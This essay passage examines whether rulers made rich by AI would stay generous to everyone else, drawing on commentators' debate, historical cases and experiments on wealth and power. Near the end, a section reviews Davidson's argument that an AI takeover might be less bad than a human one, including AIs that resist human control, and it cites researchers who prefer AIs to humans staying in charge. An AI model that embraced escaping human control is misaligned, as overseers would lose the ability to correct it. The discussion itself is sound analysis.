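Slepnev mainly objects that the slight-generosity argument counts only one weak desire, the wish to be charitable. People also like to dominate others, and he thinks that in many of them this desire is stronger. Herd replied in the comments on *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution*, an essay by Zack M. Davis about the principles Anthropic gives its AI. Herd wrote that more people give a little to charity than spit on the homeless for fun. He thinks a ruler needs only slightly more empathy than sadism for things to turn out well on average.

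He is probably right about most people. But a very rich ruler could afford to be cruel as well as kind. He could house a billion people in comfort and keep ten thousand others to humiliate, and his kindness to the billion would not help the ten thousand.

Herd also argues that past rulers mostly hurt people for gain, so they would have little reason to do so once machines could make anything. His example is late Russian serfdom, which he says he knows only from asking AI models about it. He writes that nobles squeezed their serfs for income and that sadism was rare. But he thinks sexual exploitation was probably not rare, and a richer nobility would have had no less reason for it. Powerful people also want obedience from others, which plentiful goods would not give them. Herd accepts that competition for power favours bad people, and puts the chance that a truly horrible person ends up in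 control at 1–10%.

### Other beneficiaries and other beliefs

A generous ruler might spend his money on someone else. Slepnev suggests that he could create new creatures he liked better than us, or keep some of us and discard the rest. Alexander raised a similar possibility in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025). Plutocrats who settled the galaxy might fill it with their own descendants or with people they had designed, and after a few thousand years the poor left on Earth would be a negligible share of the human population. Alexander finds this less alarming than it sounds, because plutocrats would probably treat their descendants well.

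That is little comfort to people alive today. If rulers gave others a moral weight of 0.01 but reserved 99.9% of that concern for new people, existing people would have a weight of 0.00001, and the economy would have to grow 50,000-fold before they received 40 again. Today's rulers already care about some groups far more than others, as the Gulf monarchies seem to.

Rulers may also attach conditions to their help. Slepnev imagines a ruler who puts gay people through conversion therapy or tries to breed a New Soviet Man, and who picks an AI that never contradicts him. Herd expects a basically good ruler to allow free thought. He would tolerate some vanity, jokingly giving the example of a weekly "Samday" for a ruler called Sam, in return for prosperity.

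The conditions can be much worse than a festival. The United States paid for boarding schools for Native American children, and many of the people who ran them believed they were doing good. The schools punished children for speaking their own languages, and a federal investigation confirmed at least 973 deaths in them. The model would leave out these harms because it counts money spent on people as a benefit to them.

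### Land and status

Growth doesn't create more land on Earth, so an income of 40 could buy less of it after automation. In the model, rulers initially kept 40 for themselves after paying for defence, and everyone else had 40 too. After 50-fold growth, rulers with a weight of 0.01 would keep 3,960, while everyone else would still have 40. If both spent the same share of their income on land, other people's share of the land would fall from a half to a hundredth. They could buy as much food and clothing as before, but they would have only a fiftieth as much land.

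Rulers may not want that much land, and Alexander suggests that people could move to other planets or into virtual worlds. He expects land on Earth and genuine old artefacts to remain prestige goods, but does not think unequal ownership of them would be very harmful. That seems reasonable for paintings and Manhattan penthouses, but less convincing for farmland and family homes, which people could lose to a bidder a hundred times richer.

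Status is scarce in a different way, because one person can rank higher only if another ranks lower. Alexander admits that some people would resent a neighbour whose moon was 20% bigger. He replies that wealth is only one source of status, and names Malala Yousafzai and Dolly Parton among people admired for other things.

### Leopold, the Cherokee and the Bengal famine

Slepnev supports his case with three historical examples, each of which needs some correction. The first is Leopold II, whom he describes as good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time.

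Leopold ruled the Congo as his private possession from 1885 to 1908. His agents took hostages and killed villagers to force others to collect rubber. Without a reliable census, estimates of the population loss range from about one million to more than ten million, much of it from disease and hunger. In Belgium he was a constitutional king who needed parliament's agreement. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the selectorate*, used selectorate theory rather than race to explain the difference between his rule in the two countries. Leopold needed many people's support in Belgium but only a few people's in the Congo, where, Bueno de Mesquita argues, he benefited from making those few rich. Mobutu Sese Seko, a Congolese dictator who also relied on a small circle, later looted the same country.

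This explanation undercuts the claim that Leopold was good to Belgians. Belgian men won the vote in 1893 after a general strike, so the credit belongs more to the strikers than to the king. Leopold used money from the Congo to pay for some of what he gave Belgium, such as grand buildings in Brussels and Ostend. He could be generous, but to people he had chosen. The Congo is also a poor analogy for full automation, because Leopold's profits there depended on forced Congolese labour. Slepnev concedes that a ruler with AI would not be under pressure to force people to work.

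His second example, Native Americans, comes closer. For much of the eighteenth century, French and British officials gave Native nations gifts to win their favour, because they wanted furs and military allies. After the War of 1812, the United States needed both much less. Congress authorised the removal of eastern nations in 1830, and when soldiers drove out about 16,000 Cherokee in 1838, perhaps 4,000 died. Herd exaggerates when he writes that Native Americans were wiped out, since millions live in the United States today. But he is right that the government wanted their land, so the example is mainly a warning about things that remain scarce.

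The third example is famine. Slepnev says that India had regular famines under British rule, which stopped instantly at independence and never returned. The economist Amartya Sen was nine during the Bengal famine of 1943, when dying people filled the streets, as he recalled in Prospect's *Why do we tolerate poverty?* (2014). He made a similar argument to Slepnev's in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), writing that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. Governments can easily prevent famines if they try, and elections and a free press force them to try.

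Slepnev leaves out the elections and the newspapers. China was independent too, and its famine of 1958–61 killed close to 30 million people, ten times as many as the Bengal famine, according to an article in the Los Angeles Times (1998). India's famines also did not continue regularly right up to 1947. British officials drew up rules for famine relief in the 1880s, and after the disasters around 1900 India had no famine on that scale until 1943. That year the government of Bengal never formally declared a famine, and ministers in London kept many ships for the war instead of using them to bring grain. In this case, rivalry did absorb resources that could have saved people.

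India's record of preventing famine since independence is good but not perfect. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) challenges Sen with the case of Bihar, where the authorities declared a famine in 1967, although far fewer people died than in Bengal. American wheat helped feed India during the drought, and President Lyndon Johnson released it a little at a time to press the Indian government to change its farm policy.

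Famine is also the easiest kind of hunger for voters to punish, because it is sudden and visible. Massing (2003), in *Does Democracy Avert Famine?*, reported that about 350 million Indians went to bed hungry each night while the government held more than 50 million tons of surplus grain. Sen told him it was a mistake to think democracy solves the problem of hunger. This may be the most awkward fact for the slight-generosity argument, because hundreds of millions of people went without enough food even though the food already existed and the government answered to voters.

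### People whom states already support

Davis drew the opposite lesson from present-day governments. He told Slepnev that the powerful already don't need the powerless, yet they keep them alive. His examples were people on welfare, who by his figure receive 15% of the American government's budget, and criminals. The state spends millions on prisoners' food, housing and appeals, although killing them would cost far less, and it can't be buying their votes because felons can't vote. In a world of great abundance, he argued, a pleasant retirement for all of humanity would cost pennies. Slepnev answered that the powerful still need the powerless as workers and soldiers. Davis pointed out that this doesn't address his argument, because he had picked people whose work the state doesn't need.

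Davis is right that nearly all people in prison cannot vote, but he is wrong about felons in general, because most Americans with felony convictions can vote once they have served their sentences. His question still deserves a better answer than it got. Part of the answer is that these protections cover everyone. A voter may support welfare because he could lose his own job, and fair trials because the police could arrest his son. Such voters have the power to protect their own interests. A ruling group that could never be poor or face arrest would not have this self-interested motive.

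A harder test is how states without elections treat people who can't work. Nazi Germany murdered about 70,000 disabled people in gas chambers between January 1940 and August 1941, and its propaganda emphasised the cost of their care. Hitler halted the gassings after a Catholic bishop denounced them from the pulpit and unrest spread, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients by starvation and injection. Most other dictatorships have done nothing like this, so a lack of elections doesn't by itself lead to murder. Still, Germany's rulers chose to kill these patients even though the country could easily afford to feed them.

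### What the argument requires

For slight generosity to be enough, rulers must give more as they grow richer. Under the model's logarithmic assumption they do, because they give away a constant fraction of what they have. American donors have behaved roughly this way, giving about 2% of national income for some fifty years while income per person more than doubled.

A ruler with unlimited ambitions might behave differently. Suppose he valued his thousandth star system as much as his first. He would give only until another unit did no more good, by his own values, in other people's hands than in his. If he gave 0.8 when his income was 100, he would still give 0.8 when it was 100 million. The argument therefore depends on the answer to Herd's question about how many galaxies one person could enjoy, and for someone who wants to settle as many as possible, there might be no limit.

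Rulers must also have something left to give after competing with rivals, and their generosity must extend to people alive today. Having several rulers improves the odds that at least one is generous. If one person in ten would be generous enough, a group of ten chosen at random would include such a person 65% of the time, and a group of fifty more than 99% of the time. But rulers aren't chosen at random, and one generous member is enough only if the others let that person help everybody. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that roughly 10,000 to a million powerholders would be ideal for a more demanding aim, a future close to the best possible. This estimate assumes that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen people do.

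Finally, the giving has to last. People who can't force a ruler to support them depend on him, and eventually his successor, choosing to continue. If the support had a 1% chance of ending permanently each year, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century.

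## What wealthy and powerful people are found to value

Slight generosity is enough only if the people in charge are at least slightly generous. Nobody has run experiments on absolute rulers, so the closest evidence comes from rich people and people who are likely to hold power later. Most of this evidence involves very small sums of money.

### Dividing money with a stranger

In 2015 the economists Raymond Fisman, Pamela Jakiela and Shachar Kariv and the legal scholar Daniel Markovits published an experiment with 208 students at Yale Law School, where three of the nine Supreme Court justices at the time had studied. They compared the students with 309 people aged 40 or under who broadly represented the American population, according to *Economic Inequality* (2015), an article about the study in Harvard Law School's *The Practice*.

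Each participant played a dictator game, dividing real money with an anonymous stranger who had no say in the split. In some rounds the stranger got only ten cents for each dollar the participant gave up, and in others ten dollars.

Varying the cost of giving distinguishes selfish people from those who want the largest total. Suppose a participant starts with $10. If the stranger receives only 10 cents for each dollar she gives up, she must give up $9.09 to make them equal, which leaves each with 91 cents. If she wants the largest total, she keeps the whole $10. If the stranger instead receives $10 for each dollar, a participant who wants equality gives up 91 cents and both end up with $9.09, while one who wants the largest total gives up everything and the stranger gets $100. A selfish participant keeps the $10 in both cases.

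Economists often describe such preferences with a formula. If the participant ends up with x and the stranger with y, she chooses the amounts that maximise

((1 − a)x^ρ + a·y^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here a is her moral weight, which is zero if she is selfish and one half if she counts the stranger equally with herself. A positive ρ (rho) means she leans towards the largest total, and a negative ρ means she leans towards equality. As ρ approaches zero, the formula leads to the same choices as the logarithmic formula used earlier for rulers, so the earlier model assumes a ruler exactly between the two types.

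Among the Yale students, 79.8% leaned towards the largest total, compared with 49.8% of the general sample of Americans, according to Yale Daily News' *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans*. Fisman told Bostonia, Boston University's alumni magazine, that more than 30% of the students kept nearly everything in every round, about twice the share in the general sample. Democrats outnumbered Republicans among the students by more than ten to one, yet the students cared more about the total than the Republicans in the general sample did.

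Markovits suggested that Democratic governments may redistribute little because their leaders sincerely think that is right, though he said the study did not demonstrate this. A critic in Reason objected that someone can play to win in a game and still favour government redistribution, as the financier George Soros does in markets and politics. The objection is fair, but choices in the game did help predict which participants voted for candidates they associated with redistribution. Students who leaned towards equality in the game also went to work for nonprofit organisations more often.

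A preference for the largest total might matter less after full automation. Fisman's example of lost efficiency is a tax that makes productive people work less. If machines did the work, taxing their owners would not discourage anyone from working, so a ruler who had opposed redistribution on those grounds would have little reason to keep opposing it. The students who kept nearly everything are more worrying, because their choices did not depend on how much giving cost.

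### Dutch millionaires and misdelivered letters

Two experiments in the Netherlands give a kinder picture of the rich. In 2015 Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy published a study in which people with at least €1 million in the bank divided €100 with another person. In one version the recipient had to accept the millionaire's offer. In another the recipient could refuse it, and then neither got anything.

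These millionaires gave more to people on low incomes who could not refuse the offer than to those who could, whereas a purely selfish millionaire would do the opposite. They also gave more on average than participants in any earlier study. The power to refuse is a small-scale version of the floor, so removing the floor here made the rich more generous. They may have seen the version without refusal as a chance to be charitable and the version with it as a negotiation. But €100 means very little to a millionaire, and they knew that researchers would see their choices.

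The other experiment avoided that last problem. *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2021) describes deliberately delivering envelopes to the wrong homes in a medium-sized Dutch city. The envelopes went to 180 rich households, with average wealth of about €2.5 million, and 180 poor ones, with about €27,000. Each envelope was thin enough to show a card from a grandfather to his grandson and either a banknote or a transfer card that only the grandson could use. Forwarding the letter took about three minutes, and none of the households knew that anyone was watching.

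The rich households sent on 81% of the letters and the poor ones 38%. Rich people need a €20 note less, but they also returned more of the transfer cards, which were useless to anyone except the grandson (86% against 48%). To check whether letters were getting lost in the post, the researchers posted 85 from the same neighbourhoods, and all but one arrived. When the card described a grandson who was struggling to pay his bills, poor households still returned only 53%.

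Poor households returned fewer letters the longer it had been since payday, which suggests that money worries kept some of them from doing so. In the working paper *Are the rich more selfish than the poor*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2017) used a model to allow for this stress and for the greater value of money to the poor, and concluded that rich and poor cared equally about others. The published article reaches a more cautious conclusion. After similar adjustments, the rich were still 31 percentage points more likely to return a transfer card, and the researchers could not say why.

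Neither version supports the idea that wealthier people are more indifferent to others, at least for help that takes three minutes. But *Higher income individuals are more generous when local economic inequality is high* cites studies on both sides and suggests that the results may depend partly on the country, the kind of help and whether other people can see it. If the rich give partly to be admired, a ruler who no longer needed anyone's good opinion might give less.

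### How much inequality the rich accept

A person can be kind to individuals and still see nothing wrong with a very unequal society. *Why do the rich oppose redistribution?* (Cohn, Jessen and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 465 Americans from roughly the richest 5% and 417 from the rest of the population. Pairs of online workers had spent five minutes correcting a list of identification numbers. One worker in each pair got $6 and the other got nothing, and the participants could move money between them. The participants' own money was not involved, so selfishness could not explain their choices.

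| How the workers' pay was first decided | Share moved by the richest 5% | Share moved by everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| By chance | 36.5% | 42.6% |
| By performance, with a 20% risk of losing all credit for it | 27.4% | 32.9% |
| By performance | 23.8% | 26.3% |

Moving 50% of the higher-paid worker's money to the other worker would have made their pay equal. The gap between rich and other participants was largest when pay depended on chance, and it was not statistically significant when pay depended only on performance. A quarter of rich participants left an unlucky worker with nothing, compared with 12% of other participants. Still, seven in ten rich participants divided the lucky worker's money equally. The differences among rich participants were much larger than the difference between them and other participants.

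Participants who had grown up rich behaved much like other Americans. Those who had made their own money accounted for most of the gap in tolerance of inequality. *Wealthy Americans and redistribution* (Cohn, Jessen and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the study, reports the same pattern. The pattern may be relevant to AI because many of the people who own and run leading AI companies also made their own fortunes. But the study doesn't show whether getting rich makes people more tolerant of inequality or whether tolerant people are more likely to get rich.

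Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, gave a similar task to 271 business students at Cornell University. They recruited the students in a compulsory class to avoid sampling only people who like taking surveys. On a scale where 0 means equal pay and 1 means the winner keeps everything, the students left inequality at 0.43 when pay depended on luck and 0.62 when it depended on performance. In an earlier study with the same method, the average American left it at 0.36 and 0.56.

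The students reacted much more strongly than other Americans when redistribution was wasteful. When the loser received only 50 cents for each dollar taken from the winner, the students left inequality 0.20 higher, while other Americans had barely responded to such costs. This supports what Fisman and his colleagues found at Yale. The support is useful because, as Preuss and colleagues note, later work by Nax and others traced the Yale result partly to differences in how the researchers had run the experiment with each group.

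### Technology founders and AI researchers

The rich disagree with one another about politics, and technology founders have an unusual combination of views. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, surveyed founders and chief executives of technology companies in February 2017. They received 691 replies, a response rate of 16%, and analysed the 603 from American citizens and residents. Most of these respondents were millionaires.

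Of them, 83% favoured higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, which would fall on people like themselves, and 82% wanted universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes. They were also unusually concerned about foreigners, and 44% thought trade policy should put the well-being of people abroad ahead of that of Americans. But 82% wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted unions to have less influence, compared with 33% of ordinary Democrats.

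The founders therefore wanted to give people more money but less power to bargain for it. In the earlier model, these views would increase what rulers chose to give but lower the floor. Under a ruling group like this, other people might live well as long as its members kept their opinions. The survey is nearly ten years old, and some prominent technology leaders have moved to the right since then. Most respondents ran companies far smaller than today's leading AI developers.

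The more recent evidence about AI comes mainly from journalism. Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at the leading AI companies off the record, and she described their views to Zershaaneh Qureshi in a June 2026 interview. When Sun asked the researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades, almost all of them had no idea, and they expected few jobs to be left. They were building the technology anyway, some because they were hopeful, some because they thought it inevitable and some to avoid ending up in a "permanent underclass".

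Many of the researchers Sun knows are excited about a basic income and endless leisure, but she says most Americans want to work. So even generous people in this group might offer others a life that those others would not choose. One influential person told Sun he worried less about AI taking charge than about "the monkeys", meaning humans, staying in charge. Another said he cared more about what AIs would do together in a thousand years than about what happened to humans next year.

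Sun doesn't think such views are common in the companies. Her sources are anonymous and she did not choose them at random, so her reporting can show that some influential people hold these views but not how many. It does give some support to Slepnev's worry that rulers might be generous to new beings instead of existing people, since a man who finds AIs more interesting than humans might direct his generosity to AIs.

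### From a few dollars to a fortune

Small experiments are good at comparing groups that face the same choice, and they can refute sweeping claims, such as that the rich don't care about anyone else. But they can't measure the very small moral weights that matter most to the slight-generosity argument. In the logarithmic model, someone with a weight of 0.001 who had $10 to divide would give one cent. A Yale student who kept nearly everything might therefore have a weight of zero or of 0.01, and in a rich enough economy that difference could determine whether billions of people live in poverty or comfort.

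The games can also make people look much more generous than they are. Someone who gives a stranger half of $10 has a weight of one half in the model, which implies that she would also give away half of everything she owns, but hardly anyone does. Good manners may require sharing a small windfall, but they don't require giving up a fortune. A ruler would also have to stay generous for decades despite threats from rivals and flattery from advisers. None of these experiments let participants command or frighten anyone, so they don't measure the wish to dominate.

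What people do with their own money is better evidence. The rich Americans in Cohn and colleagues' study said they gave 6.5% of their income to charity, and the others said 4.3%. Both figures look high, since Americans as a whole give about 2% of national income. Andreoni and colleagues cite American data in which 91% of households earning over $200,000 give something, and those that do give 1.8% of their income. Among households earning under $15,000, 30% give, and those that do give 3.6%. If households that give nothing are included, the averages are about 1.6% for the richer group and 1.1% for the poorer one.

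The Giving Pledge allows a clearer comparison between what rich people promise and what they do. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched it in 2010 as a public promise by very rich people to give at least half their wealth to charity. By July 2025 it had 256 signatories, counting each couple or family as one, according to Capital Research Center's *A report on the Giving Pledge*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) reported that only 13% of American billionaires had signed, so the signatories are probably more generous than billionaires in general.

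In *The Giving Pledge at 15*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) reviewed the pledge's record for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank. They found that only one living couple among the 57 original signatories had given away half their wealth (Fortune, 2026). John and Laura Arnold had given about $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left (InvestmentNews, *Gates and Buffett's Giving Pledge is 15 years old*). Eight deceased signatories had also kept the promise, including Chuck Feeney, who gave away his whole $8 billion fortune during his lifetime.

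The pledge allows the other living signatories to give the money at death, so they have not broken their word. But many are getting further from the target. Thirty-two of the original American signatories were still billionaires, and their wealth had grown by 283% since they signed, according to the Institute for Policy Studies' *New Report “Giving Pledge at 15” by the Charity Reform Initiative*. That is about 9% a year over fifteen years, so to stop their fortunes growing they would have had to give away roughly 9% more every year, on top of what they gave. If AI made fortunes grow by 30% a year, someone who gave away a tenth of their wealth annually would still double it in under five years.

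Nearly 80% of the gifts from the Giving Pledge's original signatories went to their own foundations. That money has left the donor's fortune, but the donor can usually still influence when the foundation spends it and on what. Signing the pledge is also a poor guide to how much someone gives. According to Fortune, George Soros never signed and has given away 76% of his wealth, while Warren Buffett, who helped launch the pledge, has given away 30%, though Buffett has given more in dollars. AI founders have made their own pledges, but too recently to have a comparable record of giving.

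### Who ends up in charge

A ruling group might consist of seven people, or one, and they would not be a random sample of the rich. Even if the average rich person is fairly decent, whoever ends up in charge could be dreadful.

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in an influential 2020 essay on malevolent actors that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the worst catastrophes in history, and that advanced AI could let such a person do far more harm. They wanted psychologists to develop tests that manipulative people could not cheat, so that institutions could screen candidates for very powerful jobs. However, they picked historical cases such as Hitler and Stalin because of what those men did. One would also need to count the rulers who were no worse than their subjects to know how strongly politics favours malevolent people.

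In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) argues that someone who uses AI to seize control of the world would probably be worse than a randomly chosen person. His reasons are that people vary enormously in how kind they are, and that those willing to take over are more likely to be self-obsessed and to have dark triad traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). Davidson doesn't estimate how large this effect is, though its size matters a lot.

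Suppose that one person in a hundred is truly horrible. Herd's estimate of a 1–10% chance that such a person ends up in control then implies that horrible people are between one and eleven times as likely as others to get there. If reaching the top takes four steps, and horrible people are three times as likely as others to succeed at each step, they are 81 times as likely to reach the top, and the chance that one of them ends up in control rises to 45%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a modest advantage at each step can compound into a large one.

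Being trusted also helps people win power, which puts horrible people at a disadvantage. Investors, generals and voters prefer leaders who will keep their promises. George Washington resigned his command in 1783, after winning a war that might have made him a dictator, and his reputation for giving up power helped make him president. If colleagues noticed and stopped half the horrible people at each of the four steps, the 45% chance would fall to about 5%.

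Colleagues don't always notice when an ambitious person is untrustworthy, though. In the 1920s Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev helped Stalin against Trotsky, whom they feared more, and Stalin had both of them shot in 1936. Such a person only needs to seem trustworthy until he no longer depends on the people he has fooled. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Davidson also posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, argued that conquerors were sometimes nice mainly because they needed other people's cooperation. If so, their kindness is poor evidence of their character.

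Automation would weaken this protection when it mattered most. An AI founder still has to win over investors, engineers and governments to gain power. But someone who then used AI to seize a country would need far fewer accomplices than a general planning a coup, so fewer people would have the chance to refuse. Because of this selection, people who seize power seem likely to be morally worse than average, though this is less reliably true of people who gain power by election or by building a company.

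Davidson shares Herd's hope that a ruler with secure power and plenty of everything would have less reason to hurt people. But security and plenty would not restrain someone who wanted revenge, and the hope depends on power itself not making people worse.

### Human and AI takeover compared

Davidson mainly compares such a person with an AI that takes over. He leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad, although he calls his essay a rough research note. He argues that evolution and ordinary life often reward people for selfishness, while companies train AI systems to be kind and can monitor them much more closely. He also thinks an AI would be less likely than a human to be cruel out of spite.

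Davidson acknowledges that an AI that seized power would be one whose training had failed, but says the failure might be partial. Developers try to give an AI good values and also to make it accept human control, and they could mostly succeed at the first while failing at the second. He is less confident about future systems that learn mainly from automated tasks, such as writing software. These might care mostly about getting tasks done, and fill the future with things of no value to people.

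Critics on LessWrong replied that training often gives AI systems goals their developers did not intend, and that some of those goals could lead to human extinction, which almost no human ruler would want. One added that people living under a tyrant could still hope for change, which extinction would rule out. Davidson's case that a human usurper would be bad seems stronger than his case that an AI would be better. There are many historical examples of bad usurpers, but the case for AI relies heavily on the good behaviour of chatbots in early 2025, which had no power to abuse.

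The commenters also disagreed about whether a human ruler would want other people around. One thought that once people's physical needs are met, most of what they want comes from other people, such as love, respect or fear. Another answered that AIs could be funnier, kinder and more attractive than any human, so an uncaring dictator might prefer their company. If the first commenter is right, a ruler would have a reason to keep other people alive, but a ruler who wanted to be feared would have no reason to treat them well.

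## What holding power does to a person's values

A decent person might not stay decent after taking charge of a country. The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt", and people have since used the phrase to make at least three claims. Power might change what someone wants, so that a kind person becomes less kind. It might leave their wishes unchanged but remove whatever stopped them from acting on them. Or it might cut them off from correction, because subordinates hide bad news and the powerful stop listening.

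If power only lets a founder act on wishes he already had, his behaviour when nobody could punish him should be a fair guide to how he would rule. If power changes his wishes, even careful screening could pick the wrong person. If isolation does the damage, honest advisers, possibly including an AI, could prevent much of it.

A moderate loss of kindness would matter less in a very rich economy. In the earlier model, a ruler whose moral weight fell from 0.01 to 0.005 would give away half as much, so the economy would have to grow 100-fold instead of 50-fold before other people regained their old income. Million-fold growth would be far more than enough. But no amount of growth would make up for a weight that fell to zero, or for a ruler who learned to enjoy hurting people.

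### Power and inhibition

The most influential psychological theory of power mainly supports the claim about obstacles. In *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) argue that because powerful people get more rewards and face fewer threats, they are more likely to notice what they could gain, feel good, think quickly and act on impulse. Lacking power has the opposite effect. In a 2000 working paper, the three wrote that people with little power watch for punishment, pay attention to what others want and think before they act. For example, a junior employee might sit through a meeting that seems pointless, while a chief executive might walk out.

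*From power to action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003) tested whether power makes people more likely to act. Participants who had been asked to remember a time when they had power over someone were more likely to do something about an annoying fan blowing on them. They were also more likely to act in a game that set private gain against the common good, whether acting helped or harmed the other players. This evidence suggests that power makes people pursue their goals more readily, so its effects depend heavily on what those goals are.

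Katherine DeCelles, a management professor at the University of Toronto, and her colleagues studied that question in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They measured the moral identity of 102 students by asking how important traits such as being caring, fair and generous were to their sense of who they were. Some students then wrote about a time they had felt powerful, and the others wrote about an ordinary day. Each student could take up to ten points from a pool of 500 shared with other people. Taking more points improved a student's odds in a $100 lottery, but if the group took too many, there would be no lottery.

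Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among students who had written about power, those with a weak moral identity took 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*. Those with a strong moral identity also thought more about how their choice would affect others. In a survey of 173 working adults, assertive people with a weak moral identity were more likely than timid ones to say they had cheated their employer in the past week, while assertive people with a strong moral identity were less likely to.

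Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (2017) describes several studies in which the effect of power depended on people's existing values and dispositions. In one, Dutch students shared a pool of 400 tokens with three other people, and whatever they left in it doubled before the group divided it. Competitive and individualistic students took more when they were made leader, because they felt entitled to it, but being leader made no difference to how much cooperative students took. In another, people who kept score in their relationships gave a partner more of the work when primed with power, while people who saw themselves as helpful took on more of it.

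If these studies are right, power would make good rulers somewhat better and bad ones worse, so choosing the right ruler would matter even more. But the studies found these effects in small groups of people who spent a few minutes remembering having power, and they measured moral identity by asking people about themselves. An ambitious founder would have good reason to claim a strong moral identity, and might sincerely believe the claim.

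### Leaders who set their own pay

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave people actual power over other people's money. They recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and randomly made 162 of them leaders, each with one or three followers. By default, a leader received 220 points and each follower 190. A leader could instead give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points, in which case the followers lost 60 in total. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points, in which case the followers lost 180. The followers were in the same room but had no say and never learned who their leader was.

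Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, later ran the same game with 149 leaders at another European university.

| The leader's position | Took extra points, Bendahan and colleagues (estimated) | Took extra points, Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
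| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

Having more options had an effect in both studies, but having more followers had one only in the first. Giurge and colleagues did find, however, that leaders with three followers gave less importance to general principles such as fairness when reasoning about unrelated moral dilemmas. On a standard test of this, they scored about 7 points lower, where the average was 39.

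Power may not have changed anybody's values here. The fourth option offered three times as much money as the third, so some leaders may have taken it only because it paid more. The loss was also split among three followers, so each lost 20 points instead of one losing 60, and a leader may find that easier to excuse. Both features would also apply to a ruler, who could gain enormously by taking very little from each of a billion people.

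A second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues better isolates the effect of power. Before choosing leaders, they asked everyone what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% said he should take extra points at the followers' expense. The researchers announced this result to the group. They then had 168 leaders make fifteen decisions in three stages. In the first stage, every leader had one follower. Then 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers in the second stage and the option of taking 150 points in the third, while nothing changed for the rest. The stakes were fairly high for a laboratory, with leaders earning $59 on average.

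Among leaders who had said beforehand that taking extra points was wrong, 81% of those who gained power and 53% of those who gained none did it at least once in the last two stages. Power therefore made a difference, but more than half of those who gained none also broke their own rule when keeping it cost them money and nobody could stop them. The estimated chance that leaders who gained power would take extra points in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then 39%, while the other leaders' chance stayed at around 14%.

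Leaders who had scored as honest on a personality questionnaire weeks earlier took extra points less often at first. But gaining power corrupted them about as much as it did everybody else, which is hard to reconcile with DeCelles and her colleagues' finding that good people improve with power. The two studies measured different traits, so both could be right. Still, the study with real followers and real money deserves more weight than the one that relied on a remembered feeling.

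The effect of power was strongest in leaders with high testosterone. Mead and colleagues (2018) followed up that result by testing whether power changes the person as well as their conduct. They told all 206 participants that they had scored best on a leadership test, then made half of them the boss of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards. The other half shared control equally with their partners, according to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*. Among people with high testosterone, becoming boss raised scores on the part of narcissism that involves feeling entitled and exploiting others. This is the most direct evidence that power changes what people think they deserve. But participants filled in the questionnaire soon after being promoted in a laboratory, and nobody knows whether the feeling would last a month.

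### Results that failed to replicate

Some of the best-known findings in this field have not held up. In a 2006 experiment, people who remembered having power were more likely to draw a letter E on their foreheads so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. Psychologists took this as a sign that power makes people forget other points of view. Many Labs 3, in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments, found no evidence of the effect, according to FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an atlas of replications. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) repeated the experiment in person and online, but the combined estimate was too uncertain to rule out either a moderate effect in either direction or no effect.

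The research on power posing replicated little better. The original study, with 42 people, reported that standing in an expansive posture changed hormones and made people take more risks. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated it with 200 people and an experimenter who didn't know which pose each person had held. Those who held expansive poses said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and choices did not change.

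The Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards abused students playing prisoners, is also poor evidence. Recordings that came to light decades later show a member of the research team pressing a reluctant guard to be tougher. When the psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran a similar study for the BBC in 2001 without such coaching, the guards were uneasy about their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

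These failures especially weaken the case for DeCelles and her colleagues' result, since their students also wrote about a time they remembered having power. Giurge and colleagues point out that such tasks can give participants hints about what the researchers expect. The games with real followers avoid that problem, and they provide fairly good evidence that unaccountable leaders take more, though it is much less certain whether those leaders' values change.

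### Herd's case that secure power improves people

None of these leaders had the kind of power that a superintelligence might provide. Seth Herd claims that fully secure power tends to make people better.

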